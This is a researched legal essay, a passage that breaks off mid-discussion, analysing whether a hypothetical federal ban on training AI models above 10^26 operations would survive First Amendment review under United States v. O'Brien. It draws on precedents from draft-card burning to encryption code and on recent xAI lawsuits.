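# O'Brien Intermediate Scrutiny and Compute-Threshold Bans on Frontier AI Training

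## What would a compute-threshold ban forbid, and what does the O'Brien test ask?

A compute-threshold ban is a law against training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. It aims to hold back the most capable systems by limiting an input that officials can measure. In the United States, a developer charged under such a law could invoke the First Amendment, which prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The government would probably reply that it is regulating an industrial process and burdens speech only as a side effect. Courts often judge laws that fit this description by a four-part test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a protester who burned his draft card.

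No court appears to have ruled on a compute-threshold ban. Any prediction has to draw on cases about draft cards, tents in a park, concert loudspeakers and software, and on what engineers know about how well computation indicates what a model can do.

### Training, and how to count it

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as numbers. It combines those numbers with billions of others, called weights, to predict the next token. The weights determine how the model responds, and developers set them through training rather than by hand. Developers start with random weights, run text through the model, compare each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process over trillions of tokens,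 and the result is a file containing the final weights.

Training usually has at least two stages, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Pre-training uses most of the computation and gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to refine those abilities or adapt them to a particular task. Both stages use the same underlying operations, so a single count can cover them, although a statute may have to specify whether it does.

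The unit of that count is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Two lawyers at the firm Cravath, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, define it as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into a model. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.) For most language models a short formula gives a decent estimate:

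C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards from the error to find the right adjustment takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only part of the network, so their N should include only the weights that a token passes through.

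Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25, or about 10^26 operations.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens needs far less:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 operations.

The larger run therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation as the smaller one, though the model has only seven times as many parameters. An Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. At that rate, one chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and thirty thousand would need a little over three months. Training at this scale requires a very large data centre, so a ban at that level would directly affect the companies that have them.

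Developers can reach the same total with different combinations of model size and training data. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 calculations after about 17 trillion tokens, half as many as the 500-billion-parameter model needs. For a text model, the subject of the tokens doesn't affect the count, so training it on a trillion tokens of sermons takes as many calculations as training it on a trillion tokens of chemistry. The medium can matter, because models that also learn from images and audio may need more calculations, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out.

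Lawmakers care about this number because of scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as its developers use more computation, data and parameters. Training compute is therefore a rough proxy for what a model can do and the harm it might cause. Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to repair compute thresholds rather than abolish them, still call them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn are more critical, arguing that computation is only one ingredient and that a developer with better data or methods can get similar capability from fewer operations. Both pairs of writers are discussing rules that trigger paperwork and safety duties. An imprecise proxy does more damage in a criminal prohibition, which bars developers from creating any model above the threshold.

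### The sample ban

From here on, the running example is a hypothetical one-sentence federal criminal statute under which no person may train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations. California and New York already use this figure to help identify which developers owe safety and transparency duties, but neither state forbids the training itself.

Under the sample ban, a developer could still run any existing model, for any number of users and on any subject, because answering questions takes computation but doesn't train a model. It could train the 70-billion-parameter model above, which would use a hundredth of the compute limit. On a literal reading, it could also train the 500-billion-parameter model, since 9.9 × 10^25 is 1 percent below the limit, though training on another half a trillion tokens would make the run a crime. It could publish research, including a paper explaining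 in detail how to carry out a forbidden run, and it could campaign for repeal.

The ban would prevent a developer from creating the weights that a training run above the compute threshold would have produced. No one could then speak through that model or learn from it, and a First Amendment claim would have to rest on that loss. The statute does not refer to topic, viewpoint or audience, and it has no exception for universities or for developers with a good safety record.

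### Why the level of scrutiny matters so much

Courts do not apply the First Amendment as an absolute rule, although its wording sounds absolute. They review some kinds of laws more strictly than others, and lawyers call this review scrutiny. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the three levels of scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target protected speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way to serve that interest. Few laws survive; in the words of the decision's official summary, this review is "almost always fatal in fact".

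Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws, which do not single out speech by its topic or message and can be justified without reference to what the speech says. It also applies to laws that regulate something else and burden speech only incidentally. Under this standard, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

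All legislation must at least survive rational basis review, and nearly all of it does. A court upholds a law if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could supply a rational basis for it. The legislature need not have considered those facts or proved them.

The history of *Paxton* shows that the level of scrutiny can decide a case. In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring certain pornographic websites to check that their visitors were adults. A federal trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The judge accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in protecting children but reasoned that the state could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court thought both courts had picked the wrong level, applied intermediate scrutiny, and let the law stand by six votes to three.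 Under that standard, the existence of a less restrictive alternative was not enough to strike the law down.

A developer challenging the sample ban would therefore ask for strict scrutiny. The government would ask for rational basis review, arguing that computation in a data centre is not speech, and would offer the O'Brien test as its fallback. Precedent does not clearly settle which standard applies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US legislature, the Supreme Court has been less consistent with laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational basis review. Intermediate scrutiny is the standard least likely to decide the case by itself, and evidence about the ban would matter most under it.

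### A card burned in Boston

On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft cards on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. Agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) were in the crowd. Some onlookers attacked the four men, and an agent hurried O'Brien inside. He told the agents that he had acted on his beliefs, knowing it was illegal, and let them photograph the charred remains of his card. At his trial, where he represented himself, he told the jury he had hoped to make other people rethink their attitude to the draft and the armed forces.

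The card was a registration certificate from the Selective Service System, the agency that ran the draft. Forging or altering one had been a federal crime since 1948. In 1965, as protesters began destroying their cards in public, Congress amended the law to also punish anyone who "knowingly destroys" or "knowingly mutilates" a certificate. A regulation already required men to carry their certificates at all times, and knowingly violating it was also a felony.

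O'Brien claimed that the amendment punished symbolic speech. The trial court disagreed and sentenced him to up to six years in custody under a statute for young offenders. The appeals court in Boston accepted his argument. It reasoned that not having a card was already an offence, so the new crime could only be aimed at people who destroyed their cards in public. It still upheld his conviction, but for not possessing his card. Two other appeals courts had upheld the amendment, so the Supreme Court took the case to resolve the conflict. In May 1968 it upheld the amendment and reinstated the original judgment and sentence.

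Seven justices joined the majority. Justice Marshall took no part, and Justice Douglas dissented on the separate question of whether Congress may draft men without declaring war. No justice voted to uphold O'Brien's free speech claim, though Justice Harlan added a reservation about laws that cut a speaker off from an audience.

Chief Justice Warren, who wrote the opinion, doubted that "an apparently limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever someone means to express something by it. But he assumed, without deciding, that burning the card was communicative enough to bring in the First Amendment, then examined the government's reasons for regulating the non-communicative part of the act. A judge could likewise assume for the sake of argument that a training run involves expression and ask whether the ban would survive anyway.

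### The four parts of the test

Under *O'Brien*, a law that regulates conduct and incidentally restricts speech is valid if it meets four conditions:

- It is "within the constitutional power of the Government".
- It furthers "an important or substantial governmental interest".
- That interest is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression".
- The incidental restriction on speech is "no greater than is essential to the furtherance of that interest".

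Under the condition about power, the government must have the authority to regulate the conduct, leaving speech aside. This condition was met in 1968 because Congress can raise armies and register people to do so. For the sample ban, Congress would presumably rely on its power over interstate commerce. Large AI developers buy chips, rent data centres and sell their services across the country, so a challenger would probably gain little by contesting this condition.

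To show a substantial interest, the government relied on fairly ordinary uses of the draft certificates, and the Supreme Court listed four. A man could show his certificate to prove that he had registered, which spared the agency the trouble of checking. The number and address on it made it easier for him and his local draft board to communicate. It carried a reminder to report any change of address or status. Intact certificates also made forgery and similar frauds easier to trace. All four uses served the nation's interest in a system for raising armies that could respond quickly. The opinion cites no figures on how many cards protesters had destroyed or how much this had harmed the draft.

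To decide whether the government's interest was unrelated to suppressing expression, the Court looked at where the harm came from. The amendment applied equally to a man who burned his card in private, and a missing certificate caused the same inconvenience whatever its owner had meant by destroying it. Warren compared the amendment to laws against destroying driver's licences or tax records. He contrasted it with *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the Court struck down part of a law against displaying a flag as a sign of "opposition to organized government". That part of the law punished the display only because of the message it conveyed.

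The remaining question is whether the restriction fits the interest. The Court could think of no more precise way to keep certificates available than a law against destroying them. The older rule requiring men to carry the card did not make the amendment redundant, because the two covered somewhat different wrongs. For example, someone who burned another man's card broke only the new law. Congress was in any case free to protect one interest with two statutes.

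*O'Brien* is an imperfect guide to the sample ban on this last condition. When a man burns his draft certificate, the harm the government fears is immediate, because the certificate is gone. A training run does not usually injure anyone directly. The government would forbid it mainly because some of the resulting models might later cause harm, or people might use them to cause it, even though other models from equally large runs might not. The justices in *O'Brien* did not have to consider such a gap between conduct and harm.

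### How "essential" came to mean something milder

Two decisions in the 1980s ruled out a literal reading of O'Brien's phrase "no greater than is essential," under which a judge could strike down a law whenever someone thought of a less restrictive one. They did so by bringing the O'Brien test close to the standard for rules on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a limit on loudspeakers in a park.

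*Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984) arose from a winter protest in Washington about homelessness. The National Park Service let the demonstrators put up 20 tents in Lafayette Park and 40 on the Mall. It refused to let them sleep in the tents because its regulations allowed camping only in designated campgrounds, and neither park had one. The demonstrators replied that sleeping outdoors in winter was their message. The appeals court sided with them 6–5, but the Supreme Court reversed 7–2.

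The Court held that the rule was valid however it was classified. A time, place or manner rule must be justified without reference to the content of the speech, be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and leave open ample alternative channels for communication. The majority added that the O'Brien test was "little, if any, different" from this standard. It reasoned that time, place and manner rules restrict speech directly, so it would be odd to demand more of a law that restricts conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Even the two dissenters agreed that the tests did not differ in substance. They objected that the majority had applied the common standard too gently, without making the government explain how a ban on sleeping would protect parks where it had already allowed the tents.

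The majority also refused to weigh alternatives. The appeals court had suggested that the Park Service could limit the size, length or frequency of demonstrations instead. The Supreme Court saw this as a disagreement about how much protection the parks needed, and said neither line of cases gave judges the authority to manage parks.

Five years later, in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court generalized the point. Rock Against Racism's yearly concerts at a bandshell in New York's Central Park had drawn repeated noise complaints. The city responded by requiring all performers to use its sound system and technician. An appeals court struck the rule down, reading *O'Brien* to require the city to choose the least intrusive means. It thought the city could have set a volume limit, installed a device to enforce one or, as a last resort, cut off the sound.

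The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a law can be narrowly tailored at this level of scrutiny even if a less restrictive option exists. The government's interest must be one that "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation", and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices also measured fit against the whole problem the city was trying to solve, not one performer's circumstances. A developer therefore could not defeat the sample ban merely by proving that its own planned model was harmless.

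The standard still limits the government, which may not regulate so that a substantial portion of the burden on speech does nothing to advance its goals. The majority gave the example of a total ban on handing out leaflets, which would silence many people who never litter or defraud anyone. It also quoted an earlier case, which said that a complete ban can be narrowly tailored, but only if each activity it covers is "an appropriately targeted evil".

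Justice Marshall, dissenting with two colleagues, did not believe these limits would hold. He wrote that the decision "replaces constitutional scrutiny with mandatory deference". He argued, in effect, that judges cannot tell whether a law burdens more speech than it needs to if they may not compare it with its alternatives. The objection is strong, and the majority's answer amounts to saying that the word "substantially" leaves room for judgment. But the majority's view prevailed, and *Paxton* uses much the same formula for incidental burdens today. To show a poor fit, a developer would have to argue that a large share of what the ban stops has little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Describing a milder rule, such as compulsory safety tests, would not be enough.

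### Who has to prove what

A footnote in *Clark* sets the order of proof. A person who wants to engage in conduct they call expressive must first demonstrate that the First Amendment applies to it. Otherwise, the Supreme Court reasoned, all conduct would count as expressive until the government proved the opposite. The Court thus required more than some of the appeals judges had, who thought the demonstrators needed only a plausible claim that their sleeping was expressive. Once the challenger shows that the First Amendment applies, the government commonly bears the burden of justifying the restriction.

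In a case about the sample ban, the developer would therefore first have to persuade the court that a training run is itself expressive, or that the ban burdens expression in some other way. If it succeeded, the government would have to defend the ban under the four parts of the test, with whatever evidence it has about the danger and about compute as a measure of it. If the developer failed, the ban would face rational basis review and almost certainly survive. Neither *O'Brien* nor *Clark* gives much guidance on how a challenger makes that initial showing, because the Court assumed the point in both cases.

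## Would a ban on large training runs count as a burden on expression at all?

A developer who wants *O'Brien* review has to show that a training run is connected to speech. A judge could describe the run in at least three ways. It might be industrial activity whose product is a chatbot, in which case the First Amendment may not apply. It might be conduct that also expresses something, like burning a draft card, in which case *O'Brien* applies. Or it might be part of making speech, as filming is part of making a documentary, and a court might then require a stronger justification for banning it.

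### Training as industrial activity

In 1982 an undercover deputy sheriff visited an adult bookshop near Buffalo, New York, and saw customers having sex there and offering it for money. The district attorney sued to close the shop for a year under a public health law against places used for prostitution. New York's highest court applied the O'Brien test and ruled against him because, in its view, an order against the sexual activity would have been enough and would have let the shop keep selling books.

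The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). It held that *O'Brien* was the wrong test because the sex in the shop, unlike burning a draft card, expressed nothing. Closing the shop would interrupt its book sales, but almost any penalty on a bookseller or newspaper has some similar effect. Justice O'Connor wrote in a concurrence that otherwise even arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation would require a First Amendment analysis.

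The majority said judges should still apply heightened review when "conduct with a significant expressive element" drew the penalty, or when a law about non-expressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Its example of such a law was a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper used in publications, which the Court had struck down in 1983. The state exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year, so only a handful of large newspapers paid anything.

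The government would argue that the sample ban falls under the main rule in *Arcara* because it criminalizes a run based on the number of operations. A company that passed 10^26 operations while training a model to forecast the weather would be as guilty as one training a chatbot. The developer would compare the ban to Minnesota's ink tax. Only a few companies can afford runs of this size, and they mostly use them to build models that produce language. The threshold exempts everyone else, much as the tax exempted small newspapers.

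The analogy to newsprint and ink is probably the developer's best way around *Arcara*, but it is imperfect. Newsprint and printing ink have little use outside publishing, whereas a large AI model can also write software or help design a drug. A court could reasonably find that Congress had singled out a powerful technology rather than the people who use it to speak. But the bookseller in *Arcara* could still sell the same books at another address, while a developer could not lawfully create the banned model anywhere in the country.

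Training also involves language, including trillions of tokens of text, the code that runs the process and sometimes a written statement of the values the model should have. The government would argue that this does not matter, citing *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City had picketed a wholesaler to make it agree to stop selling to non-union peddlers, an agreement that Missouri law prohibited as a restraint of trade. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the picketing, holding that a state may outlaw a course of conduct even if people carry it out partly through words.

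*Giboney* helps the government only if the conduct is illegal for some reason other than the words. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government defended a ban on supporting foreign terrorist groups as a regulation of conduct. The Supreme Court refused to apply *O'Brien* because the plaintiffs wanted to give such groups legal and political advice, and communicating that advice would itself have broken the law. The Court required a stronger justification than *O'Brien* does, but found that the government had one. The sample ban looks more like *Giboney*, since a run becomes criminal because of its size, whatever text goes into it.

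*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is the most recent of the government's main precedents here. Under a federal law, universities could lose federal money unless their law schools gave military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. An association of law schools argued that excluding recruiters was a protest against the military's policy on gay service members. All eight justices who took part ruled against the schools, holding that the law governed what schools had to do, not what they could say.

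The Court also limited *O'Brien* to conduct that is "inherently expressive". Someone who saw recruiters interviewing students off campus could not tell whether the law school disapproved of them, had run out of rooms, or had let them choose the location. The schools had to explain their reason, which the Court took as evidence that the act itself expressed little. If an explanation were enough, the Court added, a person could turn not paying income tax into speech by announcing it as a protest.

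### Does a training run communicate anything?

To judge whether conduct is expressive enough for *O'Brien*, courts often use a test from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia and National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University, a college student in Seattle hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. The state convicted him under a law against altering the flag. The Supreme Court reversed because he had intended to convey a particular message and the people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it.

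An ordinary training run does badly on both counts. Developers have many intentions when they start one, but it is hard to name a particular message they mean to convey by training a model on tens of trillions of tokens about unrelated subjects. No audience watches the run, and it produces a file of numbers that even specialists mostly cannot interpret. As with the law schools' treatment of military recruiters in *FAIR*, the public would need a separate explanation to learn what the developer meant.

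A training run could be an exception if the developer announced that it would cross the threshold at noon on a certain day to protest the ban. That would somewhat resemble O'Brien burning his draft card on the courthouse steps, but it would also resemble the hypothetical tax protester in *FAIR*. Even if the developer persuaded a judge, it would win only *O'Brien* review for the protest.

The developer could argue instead that *Spence* is too narrow. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about a St Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment does not require a "narrow, succinctly articulable message", because such a requirement would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. Courts differ on how far this loosens the test for other kinds of conduct. *Hurley* would help with the vagueness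 of a developer's message, but much less with the missing audience, since people look at paintings and parades depend on spectators.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, ask which elements of AI development resemble communication between people. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable programming languages, discuss them with each other and learn them in graduate courses. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and the weights serve as instructions to a machine. They compare AI development to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive while its foundations and lift shafts are just functional.

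If they are right, the sample ban mostly restricts unprotected activity, because it stops engineers from producing certain weights but leaves them free to write and teach the algorithms.

The weak point, which Mark and Scher acknowledge, is that a language model's function is to produce language, so critics could say that its working parts are also its expressive parts. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as an amplified form of the user's own speech, so a developer could still argue that the ban restricts the speech of people who would have used the model. Their analysis mainly concerns licences for AI models and the classification of research, not a flat prohibition. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the work as a starting point.

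The law professor Peter Salib attacks the argument from output more directly. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that when a language model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no such rights. The user only asked the question, and asking a person a question doesn't make the asker the author of the reply. The developer built a system that can say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought of or would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who are not expressing themselves when their children speak.

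If Salib is right, a developer cannot claim that a training run is an early stage of its own speech. It would have to rely on other people's interest in reading the model's answers or using them in their own speech.

### Training as the making of speech

Courts do not always ask whether a process itself communicates. The movement of a printing press conveys no message, but a ban on printing would still be a ban on speech. Two federal appeals courts have extended this reasoning to newer activities.

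Johnny Anderson wanted to open a tattoo parlour in Hermosa Beach, California, but the zoning code did not allow any. The trial judge treated tattooing as conduct that was not communicative enough to be protected. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010). It held that the First Amendment fully protects the tattoo, the process of tattooing and the tattooing business, just as it protects both the act of writing and the finished page. The court therefore did not need to apply the *Spence* test.

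Other judges had seen tattooing differently. In 2008 a federal trial judge in Illinois compared a tattooist to a sound truck, which broadcasts customers' messages but has none of its own.

*ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned an Illinois law that made it a felony to record a conversation without everyone's consent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to record police officers working in public. The prosecutor argued that making a recording is not speech. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed, reasoning that the right to publish a recording would be worth little if the state could forbid people to make one. They said *Arcara* did not apply because the law interfered at the beginning of the speech process, by restricting a common instrument of communication.

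These cases are a developer's strongest precedents. A model's answers are words that people read, and the banned model cannot produce any unless someone first trains it. But Anderson's customers got particular tattoos, and the ACLU would have had recordings of particular events, whereas a training run produces a system that will later write new text in response to future questions. Training may therefore be closer to building a recorder than to using one, and *Alvarez* does not settle whether a state could limit the building of very powerful recorders. The comparison with a sound truck also seems apt here.

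The analogy is stronger if a developer trains a model to hold particular values. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with a long document it calls a constitution. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, a 2026 guest post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, Özden argues that this kind of training is expression. Özden, then a third-year student at Cornell Law School, was writing about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over models that would assist with mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

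He builds on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. He argues that Anthropic's staff express themselves both when they write the constitution and when they train the model on it, because training requires them to keep judging whether the model refuses too much or has become preachy. He treats the weights as the finished work, like the website in *303 Creative*.

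The argument is clever, but it would not apply easily to the sample ban. In *303 Creative* both sides had agreed that the websites would be expressive, and a government defending a ban would not agree that weights are. Human judgment alone is weak evidence of expression, since an engineer also exercises a lot of it in designing a skyscraper's foundations. The ban also would not compel anyone to adopt a message, and Anthropic could still train the same constitution into any model below the threshold.

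Özden thinks that compute thresholds are content-neutral and would get only rational basis review. He would reserve *O'Brien* for a neutral rule that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model's values. But he was listing proposals that Anthropic had supported, and did not consider a criminal ban on training. His conclusion also seems hasty, because content neutrality alone does not qualify a law for rational basis review. If training is "inherently expressive", as he argues, a law that prevents a training run altogether should at least have to pass *O'Brien*.

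A developer who proved that training counts as making speech would not automatically get strict scrutiny. It would also have to show that the ban is based on content, in either its wording or its purpose. The tattooing court applied the test for time, place and manner rules, which the Supreme Court had called little different from the O'Brien test, and the recording court also used intermediate scrutiny. The challengers won both cases. That proof would still help the developer, because the time, place and manner test explicitly requires a law to leave open other ways to communicate, and a judge might be more suspicious of a rule that closes off a whole kind of expression.

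### What xAI has argued, and what judges have decided

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has argued in court that training is expression. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that every choice the company makes in developing Grok is a protected expressive act. It compares AI developers to video game designers and to social media companies that arrange users' feeds. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, likewise holds that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgment.

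According to the complaint, developers choose which sources to train on, write or approve model answers, and draft the instructions that human raters use to rank a model's responses. For example, a developer in Oklahoma City who disliked the Denver Nuggets could choose data that led its model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander rather than Nikola Jokić as the best basketball player. xAI adds that rival companies' models answer the same questions differently, which it takes as evidence that their makers hold different philosophies.

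But developers make most of these choices after pre-training, through fine-tuning or the instructions and filters they add to a trained model. Pre-training has usually taken most of the computation, and xAI's lawyers describe it in much more mechanical terms. They mention the choice of sources at that stage but explain it mainly by the need for good and varied data. Under the sample ban, a developer could still make all these choices for a model below the threshold. It would lose the extra capability that comes with scale, which is hard to describe as an editorial position. The argument that the ban burdens expression would be stronger if developers spent a much larger share of their computation on the later stages.

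The order of training may also explain why Salib and xAI describe the same technology so differently. Salib emphasizes a model's ability to say almost anything, which comes from pre-training. xAI's lawyers focus on the later stages, which steer the model towards what its developer wants.

xAI has an answer to Salib's point that nobody with rights is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive political propaganda by post from abroad, although its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. xAI argues that users likewise have a right to receive Grok's answers, whoever or whatever the speaker is. This is a serious argument against a law that alters or blocks an existing model's answers. It is weaker against the sample ban, because the answers at stake would come from a model that nobody has built. Lamont's mail already existed,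 and the post office was holding it.

The Colorado court has not ruled on any of these arguments. The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side, arguing that the state's effort to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory. Days later, with the parties' agreement, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law and of any replacement passed in the same session. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the judge based the order on cost, efficiency and fairness to the parties rather than the merits.

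In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one about automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). xAI wrote its account of training to challenge the old law, so it may have to amend its complaint. It has to ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no First Amendment ruling as of mid-November.

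xAI did get a ruling in California, where it sued to block a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of the decision by Judge Jesus Bernal, who refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Because the law compels companies to publish something, he could treat it as a speech regulation without deciding whether training is speech.

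Judge Bernal classified the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, and applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. He also rejected its argument that California was targeting training data to influence what models say, because nothing in the statute suggested this.

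xAI, which has since changed its name to SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court that decided the tattooing case. It asked the judges on November 18, 2026 to reverse, and they had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, expect the appeal to affect many other disclosure laws, because courts disagree about when compelled statements count as commercial speech. It has much less bearing on a compute-threshold ban, under which a developer would not have to publish anything. The judges would have to go well beyond the dispute to decide whether the training itself is expression.

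xAI has also challenged a Minnesota ban on technology that makes realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The trial court denied an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. xAI appealed. That law concerns what an AI system produces, so even a ruling on the merits might say little about how a company trains one.

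### Why a judge may assume the answer

Because there is so little precedent on training, a judge might prefer not to decide whether it is expression. The Supreme Court avoided that kind of question in its 2025 TikTok ruling, as it had in *O'Brien* and *Clark*, by assuming that the First Amendment applied and upholding the law anyway. In *FAIR*, the Court found that excluding recruiters was not inherently expressive, but added that the law would pass the O'Brien test even if the test applied.

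Caution is a good reason to do the same with the sample ban. A ruling that training is speech could reach far beyond compute thresholds, into consumer protection, discrimination law and rules about dangerous products, while the opposite ruling could leave developers with little defence if a government ordered them to train models to praise it, as in Özden's hypothetical "Patriotic AI Act". A judge who thought the sample ban would survive intermediate scrutiny could uphold it without setting either precedent.

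Only a judge who upholds the ban can take this shortcut of assuming that the First Amendment applies. A law that does not burden expression does not have to pass the O'Brien test, so a judge who wanted to strike down the ban on free speech grounds would first have to hold that the training run is expressive or that the ban burdens expression in some other way. A higher court could then reverse on that holding alone, without considering the government's evidence of danger.

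The shortcut also doesn't resolve the developer's request for strict scrutiny. A judge who assumed that training is fully protected speech would still need to find the ban content-neutral, in both wording and purpose, before applying intermediate scrutiny.

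## How have courts applied the test to software and apps?

The closest precedents concern encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs, files for printing guns, and TikTok. In each case, challengers argued that a law about technology abridged speech, and the government replied that it was worried about what the technology did. Judges have usually accepted that reply and reviewed the law under *O'Brien* or the very similar standard courts use today. Two challengers to the encryption rules won on appeal, but one court withdrew its opinion and the other sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

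### Encryption on a diskette

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled exports of encryption software through the same list that covered tanks and body armour. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked whether the list covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included the source code for several encryption algorithms. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. It must be translated into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. The department said that the list did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a "defense article", which he could not export without a licence.

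Karn sued in a federal trial court in Washington and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) assumed that the First Amendment covered the code but held that the export rule was content-neutral and met the O'Brien test. Officials were controlling the diskette because a foreign user could load it into a computer and hide messages from American intelligence, whatever ideas the code conveyed. Karn argued that the technology did not endanger national security, but Richey refused to weigh that claim, calling it a political question for Congress and the President.

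Karn thought it arbitrary to control a diskette but not a book with the same text. The distinction makes some sense if the government cares only about function, because only the diskette is ready to use. The sample ban would draw a similar line between describing a forbidden training run and carrying it out.

*Karn* is a weaker precedent than it looks because no higher court has endorsed Richey's reasoning. On appeal, Karn argued that officials had classified the diskette by its content, which would call for strict scrutiny. While the appeal was under way, the President moved control over nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without resolving the point.

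Two professors who challenged the export rules did better, at least for a while. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for him. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, concluded that cryptographers use source code to share ideas and check each other's work. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool.

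The majority treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint instead of applying the O'Brien test. A prior restraint requires people to get official permission before they speak. Courts are especially suspicious of these rules because an official can quietly turn away speakers the government dislikes. Fletcher found that the export rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

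In September 1999, less than five months after the decision, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but it is not binding. Even if it were, it would not help much against the sample ban, which has no licensing scheme and gives officials no say over who may train a large model.

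Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western's law school. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Commerce Department rules treated posting them online as an export. Officials told him the controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. They let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he might need a licence to export it in electronic form.

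The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that the code's function overshadowed anything it expressed. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should consider the code's function later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

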